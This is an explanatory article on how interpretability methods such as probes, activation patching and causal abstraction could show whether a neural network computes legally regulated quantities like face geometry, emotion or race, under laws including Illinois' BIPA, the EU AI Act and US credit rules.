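# Using interpretability evidence to show whether a neural network computes a legally regulated quantity

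## Laws that name a computation, and the parts of a network they could refer to

Some laws and safety rules apply to a computer system only if it performs a particular computation. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they take a "scan of hand or face geometry". US federal law bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, and the European Union bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. A value or inference that a rule names is a *regulated quantity*. In ordinary software, an inspector can look for the lines of code that calculate it. A neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from many numbers that an automatic training process has set. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, offers several ways to look for a regulated quantity, and judges, regulators and auditors need to know how far to trust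 these methods.

A lawsuit against Facebook shows the difficulty. Illinois users sued over Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised people in uploaded photographs, and the case depended largely on whether the software scanned face geometry. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment Motions* (2018), by Judge James Donato, describes the dispute. The two sides had no serious disagreement about the text of the source code, but they disagreed about what the code did. The plaintiffs' expert, Atif Hashmi, concluded that it located the eyes, nose, mouth and chin and then turned the face into numbers representing those features. Facebook replied that its technology "learns for itself what distinguishes different faces", using unknown criteria. Its expert, Matthew Turk, held that it analysed every pixel in the image rather than any particular feature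 a person would point to, and that it would calculate a "face signature" even for a picture of something other than a face. Donato left the question to a jury, but the case ended in a $650 million settlement before a jury answered it, as he noted in a later case in the same court's *Order re Summary Judgment and Status Conference* (2022).

### Inside a neural network

A neural network takes a list of numbers as its *input*: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or an applicant's income and debts. The numbers pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple function such as replacing every negative number with zero. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

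$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer before, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the weights and constants, and $f$ is the simple function. The numbers in $h_l$ are the layer's *activations*. The pattern they form for one input is the layer's *representation* of that input. The last layer produces the *output*, which might be a probability of default, a name or a warning.

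The weights start out random. In *training*, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Developers choose the examples, the measure of error and the arrangement of the layers, but nobody chooses what a given activation stands for. Facebook's phrase "learns for itself" fairly describes this process but doesn't specify what the finished network calculates. Training might well produce a network that measures the distance between the eyes, because doing so reduces the error. Turk's account of how the system came about is therefore compatible with much of Hashmi's account of what it ended up computing.

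Face recognition networks usually produce an *embedding*, a vector that summarises the face. The network is trained so that photographs of the same person give vectors that are close together and photographs of different people give vectors that are far apart. The system then recognises someone by measuring the distance between a new embedding and the stored ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that the "faceprints" in Apple's Photos app, the subject of an ongoing Illinois lawsuit, consist of 128 numbers each. This kind of design does not require any one of those numbers to correspond to a nose or a jaw.

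Real products often combine learned and hand-specified steps. Facebook accepted that its research paper on DeepFace described its technology. DeepFace first finds six points, at the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth, and uses them to align the face. A later step turns the aligned image into a representation that, according to the paper, captures correlations between distant features such as the position and shape of the eyes and of the mouth. An inspector can print out the six points and compare them with the photograph, but cannot tell from the code which activations in the representation carry the shape of the eyes, or whether recognition depends on those activations.

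### Four places to look

A regulated quantity, such as race in a lending model, can be an input to the system, something it encodes, something it uses, or an output.

Race is an input if the application file has a field for it, and anyone with a list of the model's fields can check this. Race is an output if the system returns it, for instance as a label for each applicant, and anyone who can run the system can check that.

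Race is *encoded* if some decoder can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network relies on it. A model that is not given race as an input may still encode it, because postcodes and employment histories correlate with race in the United States. Encoding is a weak condition, because something can encode a quantity without computing it. For example, a digital photograph encodes the geometry of a face, since a good enough program could measure it from the pixels, but storing the photograph does not calculate that geometry.

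A network *uses* race if race is causally responsible for some of its output on the kind of inputs it receives in practice. Roughly, changing what the network represents about race, and nothing else, would change some lending decisions. Training can leave the weights on the race field near zero, in which case the network has race as an input but doesn't use it. A network without race as an input can still use it through a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for the protected attribute. The proxy may be a field the lender supplied, such as postcode, or a variable the network computes internally from names, addresses and shopping habits.

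Examining a network's internals is necessary only to determine which quantities it encodes and which it uses. These are easy to confuse, and how much the confusion matters depends on the legal rule.

### The Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act concerns deriving a quantity. Under the Act, a company may not collect or capture a person's biometric identifier or biometric information without informed consent, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and excludes photographs. It defines "biometric information" as information based on such an identifier and used to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". This does not include information derived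 from an excluded item, such as a photograph.

Under these definitions, liability for a face embedding can depend on an intermediate step. If the software first computes a scan of face geometry from a photograph and then computes the embedding from that scan, the embedding is based on a covered identifier. If it computes the embedding directly from the photograph, the company can argue that it holds only information derived from a photograph. This argument works only if there is no scan, because federal courts have refused to extend the exclusion to every scan made from a photograph. The network's activations may contain the only evidence of whether the software computes such a scan.

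A company that captured a scan would have needed consent even if it never used the scan to make a decision. Encoding face geometry is not enough to trigger the Act, because every clear photograph encodes it and the legislature excluded photographs. The Act must therefore require something more than encoding face geometry but less than using it in a decision, and it does not specify what.

The Act is in force, and its current definitions date from an amendment of August 2024. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The same amendment limited each person to "at most, one recovery" for repeated collections of the same identifier. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*. Large cases continue despite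 this limit. On 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end the suit over Apple's faceprints but decertified one of its three classes.

### Emotion, race and honesty as inferences

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that concern inference. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people into groups "to deduce or infer" certain sensitive traits from their biometric data. The traits are race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, and a person's sexual orientation or sex life.

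The emotion ban depends on what counts as recognising an emotion. A recital to the Act lists happiness, sadness, anger and shame as emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, summarised in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, a system recognises an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. This distinction is hard to find in a trained network because smiles and happiness go together. A network built only to detect smiles will probably have activations from which a *probe* (a small model trained to predict a quantity from activations) can predict happiness fairly well, so a successful probe would not distinguish the lawful system from the banned one.

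Much of the Act's wording refers to a system's purpose and output. It defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and biometric categorisation by the purpose of assigning people to categories. A face recognition network that encodes race but reports only identities is therefore probably outside the ban. A hiring system is harder to classify if it computes a candidate's emotion internally and lowers their score because of it, but never reports the emotion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* address a similar problem under a different ban, on predicting crime from personal profiles alone. A system that scores neighbourhoods for crime is in principle outside that ban. If the system then uses the neighbourhood's score when it profiles a resident,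 the Commission treats it as a system about persons, which the ban in principle covers. By that reasoning, an intermediate value can change a system's legal class once a later step uses it.

These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, left the wording of both bans unchanged but added Article 4a, which matters to anyone testing a network for race. Training a probe for race requires examples labelled by race, and European privacy law gives such data special protection. Article 4a lets AI providers process it to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would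 not do. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. The access restriction seems to pose a problem for outside auditors.

State lie-detector laws in the US resemble the emotion ban, with one difference that changes what evidence could show. Massachusetts (General Laws, chapter 149, section 19B) forbids employers to subject workers or applicants to lie-detector tests, and its definition covers devices used for the purpose of purporting to detect deception or assess honesty. Because of the word "purporting", a device can be covered even if it doesn't work. If a video-interview product gives candidates an honesty score and an expert finds no trace of honesty in its activations, the expert has shown that the product does not work but has probably not given the employer a defence.

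### Patient-care tools and driver monitoring

A US health regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, comes closest to a rule about inputs. It forbids hospitals and other covered bodies to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race" or certain other traits, including sex, age and disability, and then to mitigate the risk of discrimination. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, an unofficial copy, gives the wording. Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 92*, a copy from August 2026, still lists the section.

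The phrase "or factors" is open to interpretation, because a variable that the network computes internally and that tracks race closely could count as a factor that measures race. However, in a letter to users of these tools, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described the duty as applying to tools that "contain inputs that measure race", which suggests a narrower reading. HHS added the duties to identify and mitigate after commenters pointed out how hard it is to tell whether a tool includes discriminatory features, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. A hospital that buys a tool seldom has access to its activations, so "reasonable efforts" will mostly mean reading the vendor's documentation and asking questions.

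EU vehicle rules, by contrast, require some systems to work without a regulated quantity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which is in force, requires systems that warn drowsy drivers to function in normal operation without biometric information, including facial recognition. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, these systems have been compulsory in new types of vehicle since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024, with a proposed exemption for slow vehicles. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* reported in July 2026 that EU vehicle safety rules now also require systems that warn distracted drivers. A companion rule covers these systems, and the 2023 draft before the Council of the EU requires them to function "without relying on biometric personal data of any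 vehicle occupants".

"Relying on" describes use. The definition of the forbidden data covers data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Data can allow identification without anyone identifying the driver, so this part of the test is closer to encoding. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not include this identification condition. The same activations, computed from video of a driver's eyes, might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the distraction rule.

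It is also harder to show that a network does not compute something than to show that it does. If one probe fails to recover drivers' identities from the activations, a better probe may succeed. A manufacturer would have stronger evidence if it showed that the vehicle stores no faces to match against, or that the warnings stay the same when identity information is removed. This matters in practice because identification may run alongside the warning system. Biometric Update, for example, describes a driver-monitoring start-up, Mettis AI, that uses facial recognition to attach driving data to the correct person.

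### Credit, and two kinds of discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants on the basis of race, sex and certain other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. Whether a network uses one of these characteristics is a central question here, and a change in 2026 has made it more so.

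American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant starts by showing a gap like this. The lender then has to justify the practice by a legitimate business need, and the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same need. No one has to show that the model used race. In a disparate-treatment case, the gap is only circumstantial evidence, because the lender can reply that the model used income and debt, which differ between the groups.

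For decades regulators accepted both theories under the Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include disparate-impact liability. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) cites this order as background to the CFPB's change. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to KPMG's summary (2026), the CFPB reasoned that "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years of the Act, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The effective date was 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial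 Protection Bureau*, 2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The rule does not change other statutes. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read it to allow disparate-impact claims.

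Under the CFPB's reading, though, someone who suspects a credit model of discrimination can no longer rely on approval rates alone. They have to show that the decisions were made because of race, and if the application file has no field for race, the best technical evidence may be inside the model. The lender, in turn, wants to show that its model does not use race. A probe that recovers race from the activations is little help to either of them, because a model can encode race without using it in its decisions.

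Even good evidence that a model uses race might not establish disparate treatment. A model could reconstruct race from names and postcodes and lower some scores as a result, without anyone at the lender intending it or knowing. This could be seen as disparate treatment, because the decisions depended on race, or as an unintended effect of a neutral policy, which the CFPB has placed outside the Act. An experiment on the activations is central evidence if the legal test is what the decisions depended on, but if the test is what the lender intended, the experiment matters most after the lender has seen the result and kept using the model.

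## What it means for a network to compute a quantity

Laws on AI depend on verbs such as "infer", "measure" and "rely on", but legislators have not explained how to apply them to a neural network. Computer scientists and philosophers have definitions that could supply the missing explanation. These definitions range from very lenient to very strict, and even a model with two activations can meet one and fail another.

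### A model that carries the postcode and ignores it

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income $x_1$ and a score for the applicant's postcode $x_2$. One layer computes two activations, and the output adds them together:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$$

The postcode enters $h_1$ with a plus sign and $h_2$ with a minus sign, so it cancels out of the credit score. Ana and Ben both have an income of 5, but Ana has a postcode score of 1 and Ben has a postcode score of 3. Both get a credit score of 10, as would anyone else with their income. Yet an auditor who sees the activations can read the postcode score exactly, as $(h_1 - h_2)/2$, which gives 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben.

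The auditor might then try *activation patching*, which means replacing some activations in one run with those recorded in another. Ana and Ben differ only in their postcodes. Copying both of Ben's activations into Ana's run leaves her score at 8 + 2 = 10, but copying only $h_1$ raises it to 8 + 4 = 12. The auditor could mistake that rise for proof that the postcode affects the score.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Credit score | Implied income | Implied postcode score |
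|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Ana with Ben's $h_1$ | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana with Ben's $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The last two columns come from solving the equations for income, which is $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, and the postcode score, which is $(h_1 - h_2)/2$. Patching $h_1$ alone puts the model in the state of an applicant with an income of 6 and a postcode score of 2, who is neither Ana nor Ben. The credit score rose because the implied income rose.

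Patching both activations gives the right answer only because Ana and Ben have the same income. This is the same as running Ben's application, so if he earned 7, the result would be his score of 14. To isolate the effect of postcode, the auditor changes Ana's postcode score from 1 to 3 while keeping her income fixed. This means adding 2 to $h_1$ and subtracting 2 from $h_2$, which leaves Ana's credit score at 10.

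### Decodable by some function, or by a linear one

Write $z(x)$ for the value of the regulated quantity on input $x$, and $h(x)$ for the activations at some layer. The weakest definition is that some function $g$ recovers the quantity:

$$g(h(x)) = z(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in the population}$$

A quantity is encoded in a layer if some function $g$ can calculate it from the layer's activations, though in practice people accept a small error rate. This definition doesn't limit how complicated $g$ may be. If a layer is *injective*, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same activations, then $g$ can recover the whole input and calculate anything from that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely have this property before training, if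 one ignores rounding. So if encoding a quantity counts as computing it, an untrained transformer already computes every quantity that its input determines.

Few legal wordings are that loose. The closest is probably the driver-distraction rule, which refers to data that "allow" identification. The Illinois law excludes photographs, so it needs a stricter standard.

A stricter definition allows only a linear $g$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

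$$z(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

For the postcode, $w = (\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ and $b = 0$. The next layer of a network first takes weighted sums, so it can read a linearly decodable quantity in one step. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call linear decodability a decent heuristic for whether a later part of a system can easily read the information.

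Linear decodability can also show where a network has extracted a quantity from its input. The distance between two eyes is not a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, since the eyes may be anywhere in the picture. If it is a weighted sum of the activations at the tenth layer, then the earlier layers have made explicit something that was only implicit in the photograph. Extraction in this sense would be a sensible reading of a "scan of face geometry", and it would also suit the hospital rule's "factors that measure race". The postcode is linearly decodable in the lender's model too, but the layer has not extracted it, because it was already an input.

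A successful linear decoder is weak evidence that the network computes the quantity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practices, cites this inference as an example of measuring one thing and making a claim about another. In the same paper, a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights.

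### Used, with something held fixed

To define use, one has to split the activations into a part $z$ that carries the quantity and a remainder $r$, so that the output is some function $F(z, r)$. The network uses the quantity if swapping in another person's $z$, with $r$ unchanged, changes the output often enough to matter. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, work with essentially this measure, which they call influence. It is the probability that the swap makes a difference for two people $x$ and $x'$ drawn at random:

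$$\iota = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\big[\,F(z(x), r(x)) \neq F(z(x'), r(x))\,\big]$$

The answer can depend on the choice of remainder. If the remainder is income, the output is $2r$ and the postcode has no influence. If the remainder is $h_1$, the output is $2h_1 - 2z$, because $h_2 = h_1 - 2z$, and the postcode has a large influence. Replacing Ana's postcode score with Ben's while $h_1$ stays at 6 lowers her credit score from 10 to 6. Both calculations are correct. They differ because $h_1$ is the sum of income and postcode, so raising the postcode while the sum stays fixed lowers the implied income from 5 to 3.

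Most lawyers would want income held fixed, because the natural reading of "on the basis of race" in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act compares applicants with the same finances. "Relying on", in the vehicle rule, is also about use, so a test of it also requires choosing what to hold fixed. That choice is easy with two inputs but harder in a real network, where everything else consists of thousands of activations that nobody has labelled.

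### Proxy use

Datta and colleagues also set out to define when a model uses a protected attribute through a proxy. They treat the model as a program and look for an intermediate result $U$ that is strongly associated with the protected attribute $Z$ and also influences the output. They measure association by

$$d(U, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U, Z)}$$

where $H(U \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about $U$ for someone who knows $Z$, and $H(U, Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. A model has *proxy use* of $Z$ if some intermediate result reaches a chosen threshold $\epsilon$ for association and another threshold $\delta$ for influence. The association has to run in both directions because, given enough inputs, someone could predict race from the inputs of almost any model.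 A one-way test would condemn them all.

The examples involve a bank and four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. Lending only in the two white postcodes is proxy use of race, but lending in one white and one Black postcode is not, although the bank could have inferred race from the same data. A more devious bank favours the white postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its approvals then show no association with race, so comparing approval rates would miss the proxy use, even though the program still contains a step that separates white from Black postcodes and affects who gets an offer.

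Could one detect proxy use without opening the program? Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition should have:

- If the protected attribute is an input and influences the output, the model has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect calculation of it from the other inputs does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- If the inputs are statistically independent of the attribute, there is no proxy use.

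No definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can have all four. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, proves this using a cancellation like the one in the lender's model. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent coin flips and let $Y$ record whether they differ, written $Y = X \oplus Z$. A model that outputs $Y \oplus Z$ plainly uses $Z$. But substituting $X \oplus Z$ for $Y$ gives $X \oplus Z \oplus Z$, which equals $X$ and is independent of $Z$.

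They therefore tie their definition to how the program is written, so rewriting a model can change whether it has proxy use. In the example of Ana and Ben, one intermediate result is the $x_2$ inside $h_1$. It is a perfect proxy for the postcode, and changing it without changing the $x_2$ inside $h_2$ changes the output, so the lender's model has proxy use of the postcode. If the model is rewritten as $y = 2x_1$, it has no proxy use, although every applicant gets the same score as before. A court that adopted the definition as it stands could hold a lender liable for a variable that never affected anyone's score.

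The definition is more useful for finding steps that deserve a closer look. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records to predict high income, which stood in for loan approval in a scenario where the bank had removed gender from the data. The tree's first question was about relationship status, and the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". Datta and colleagues leave it to a human judge to decide whether such a proxy is acceptable. In another dataset, the proxy for gender was joblessness, which a lender could defend as relevant to credit.

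As a legal test, proxy use combines the hospital rule's "factors that measure race" with credit law's question of whether a decision was made "on the basis of" race. It also resembles the European Commission's reasoning about neighbourhood crime scores that feed into a resident's profile. The search for proxy use goes through every sub-expression of a program. This is feasible for decision trees and linear models, but *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* notes that a deep network written out in this way would be prohibitively large.

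### Causal abstraction

The definitions so far each concern a single quantity, but a more ambitious approach compares the whole network with a simple algorithm, step by step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. *Causal abstraction* tests the steps by intervening on them.

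Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A translation $\tau$ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ pairs each intervention $i$ on the network with one on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention in the chosen set. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This agreement alone doesn't locate anything, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. To say where a variable sits in the network, one must also assign it a group of activations of its own. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first recode the layer with a reversible function, the *alignment map*, and assign the variable some of the new coordinates.

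The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*. It takes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs both through the network, recodes the layer, replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, converts back and lets the run finish. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of tests in which the two outputs agree:

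$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } k = \text{algorithm's output after swap } k\big]$$

Researchers usually have a program adjust the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, then report the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Causal abstraction fits laws that describe a series of steps. Under the Illinois law, an embedding is biometric information if it is "based on" a scan of face geometry. The matching algorithm measures the geometry from the pixels, then calculates the embedding from the geometry. If swapping only the geometry of one face into another changes the embedding as this algorithm predicts, the claimant has evidence for each step. The emotion ban could apply similarly to a hiring system that estimates a candidate's mood and lowers the candidate's score because of it.

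Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition suits legal purposes because a camera system that mistakes a tired worker for a sad one has presumably still inferred an emotion. Scoring a probe against workers' true feelings would count that case as a failure to find the emotion, whereas a variable in the algorithm can stand for the system's mistaken estimate.

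The lender's expert proposes an algorithm with two variables, income $I$ and postcode $P$, and the output $2I$. The claimant's expert proposes the variables $Q = x_1 + x_2$ and $P$, and the output $2Q - 2P$. Each expert can use a linear map to recode the two activations as the proposed variables, and each will get an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on every possible pair of applicants. Yet the postcode lowers the score in the claimant's algorithm and has no effect on the score in the lender's.

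### Any network, any algorithm

The trouble extends well beyond this example. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is injective, so no information about the input disappears.
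- At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own coordinates.
- The network performs the task correctly.

In outline, the proof works because no two inputs share the same activations, so a complicated enough map can identify each input from its activations and label it with whatever values the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of labels to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

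For a credit model that meets the assumptions, the theorem covers both an algorithm that predicts the applicant's race before reaching the model's decisions and one that reaches the same decisions without using race. If the expert could choose any map, perfect accuracy for either algorithm would not show that the model uses it.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they can be found in practice. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of short number lists and must answer yes if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. With a sufficiently complex map, an algorithm for this task reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In the other task, a language model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply the name Juana. The alignment was perfect for untrained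 models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It was also possible for the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. In these cases, the map itself had learned to do a task that the network could not do.

Ambiguity can arise even without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possibility. They tested two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. They also started from parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found many such parts, each with several valid interpretations.

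Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can single out one value for it. The explanation of the XOR network is not identifiable in this sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Many explanations may fit because the evidence is limited, in which case the remedy is to restrict which explanations count. The network may also really contain several mechanisms that would each suffice, which calls for more targeted interventions. Reporting one well-fitting algorithm is therefore only part of an expert witness's job, since the opposing expert may find another.

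### An older argument about rocks

In a similar, earlier dispute among philosophers, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, under a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. A computation is a sequence of states, and a rock also passes through a sequence of states as it warms and cools. The naive definition allows us to label the rock's first state as the computation's first state, its second as the second, and so on.

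David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the state of a real computation has several components, and that an object implements the computation only if each component corresponds to a separate part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that happen not to arise. A rock does not meet these conditions, even if its states match the computation's sequence.

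Causal abstraction includes much of what Chalmers asked for, because it gives each variable its own coordinates and requires the network to respond correctly to interventions. But the theorem shows that nearly everything still satisfies the definition, so Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. They are inclined to accept its conclusion. A map that satisfies the definition does give someone control over the network in principle, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. They deny, however, that every true statement of this kind explains much. In court, the statement "the network implements an algorithm that infers race" could therefore be true and still be worthless as evidence. The important question is which further restrictions make such a statement informative.

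### Linear maps, simplicity and new inputs

One obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experimental results are more encouraging. In the language-model task, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's performance during training. Geiger and colleagues report that a simple rotation of the activations was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained on the matching task.

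But networks can store information in non-linear ways. Researchers have found this in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but disagree about whether it is common in large ones. A linear search could miss a quantity that the network uses, which would favour the defendant.

A linear map can also make a feature appear to control the output when in normal operation it does not. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose one direction in the activations separates inputs by the feature, and an unrelated direction affects the output. A linear map can join the two, so that a swap reads its value from the first direction and moves the activations along the second. In the credit case, a network might encode race in one direction and debt in another, and a map that joined them would make race seem to drive the decision. The claimant's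 algorithm for Ana and Ben is a simpler example, since it reads the postcode but changes the implied income.

*Parasite Features* demonstrated the effect with a nonsense grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model that doesn't follow this rule appeared to follow it under a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Two-digit addition was a more worrying case, because researchers had seriously proposed that a model uses a "carry the one" variable. Using the map, the paper identified such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions where the map had located the variable only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed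 the variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Pure rotations did not align these features consistently, but a version of the paper's theorem covers rotations too, under stricter conditions.

Another proposal is to prefer the simplest algorithm or the simplest map. This would favour the lender, whose formula $2I$ is shorter than $2Q - 2P$. Geiger and colleagues argue that trained networks tend to find compact solutions, so a compact description is more likely to predict what they will do. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. The simplest description can also misrepresent the mechanism. Here it omits the sum and the difference that the lender's model computes before it arrives at twice the income.

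The most useful of the three restrictions is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. Geiger, Harding and Icard make prediction central to their account for the same reason. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. An auditor could fit a map on applicants from some states and test it on applicants from others.

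The new inputs have to differ in kind from those the map was trained on, because the spurious grammar rule and the spurious carry variable both held up on fresh examples of the same kind. No new data could decide between the two experts in the postcode case, because both algorithms are exact for every possible applicant. The legal question, which compares people with the same income, does decide between them. Since income and postcode are both inputs, anyone can make that comparison by changing only the postcode on the form. Race is usually not on the form, and then someone has to decide before running the test which other facts about the applicant must stay the same.

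## Probes: reading a quantity from activations

When race or emotion is neither an input nor an output of a network, researchers usually look for it by training a probe on the network's activations. Probes are attractive as evidence because they are easy to build and produce a single score, but that score can lead people to wrongly conclude that the network does or doesn't compute the quantity.

### How to build a probe

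Suppose an employer uses a network to assess video interviews, and an auditor wants to know whether its tenth layer encodes happiness. The auditor would:

1. Collect 5,000 clips and label each one "happy" or "not happy".
2. Run every clip through the network, without changing its weights, and record the tenth layer's activations, say 512 numbers per clip.
3. Fit the probe on 4,000 of the clips.
4. Score the probe on the other 1,000 clips, making sure that no candidate appears in both sets.

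A linear probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A program adjusts the 512 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

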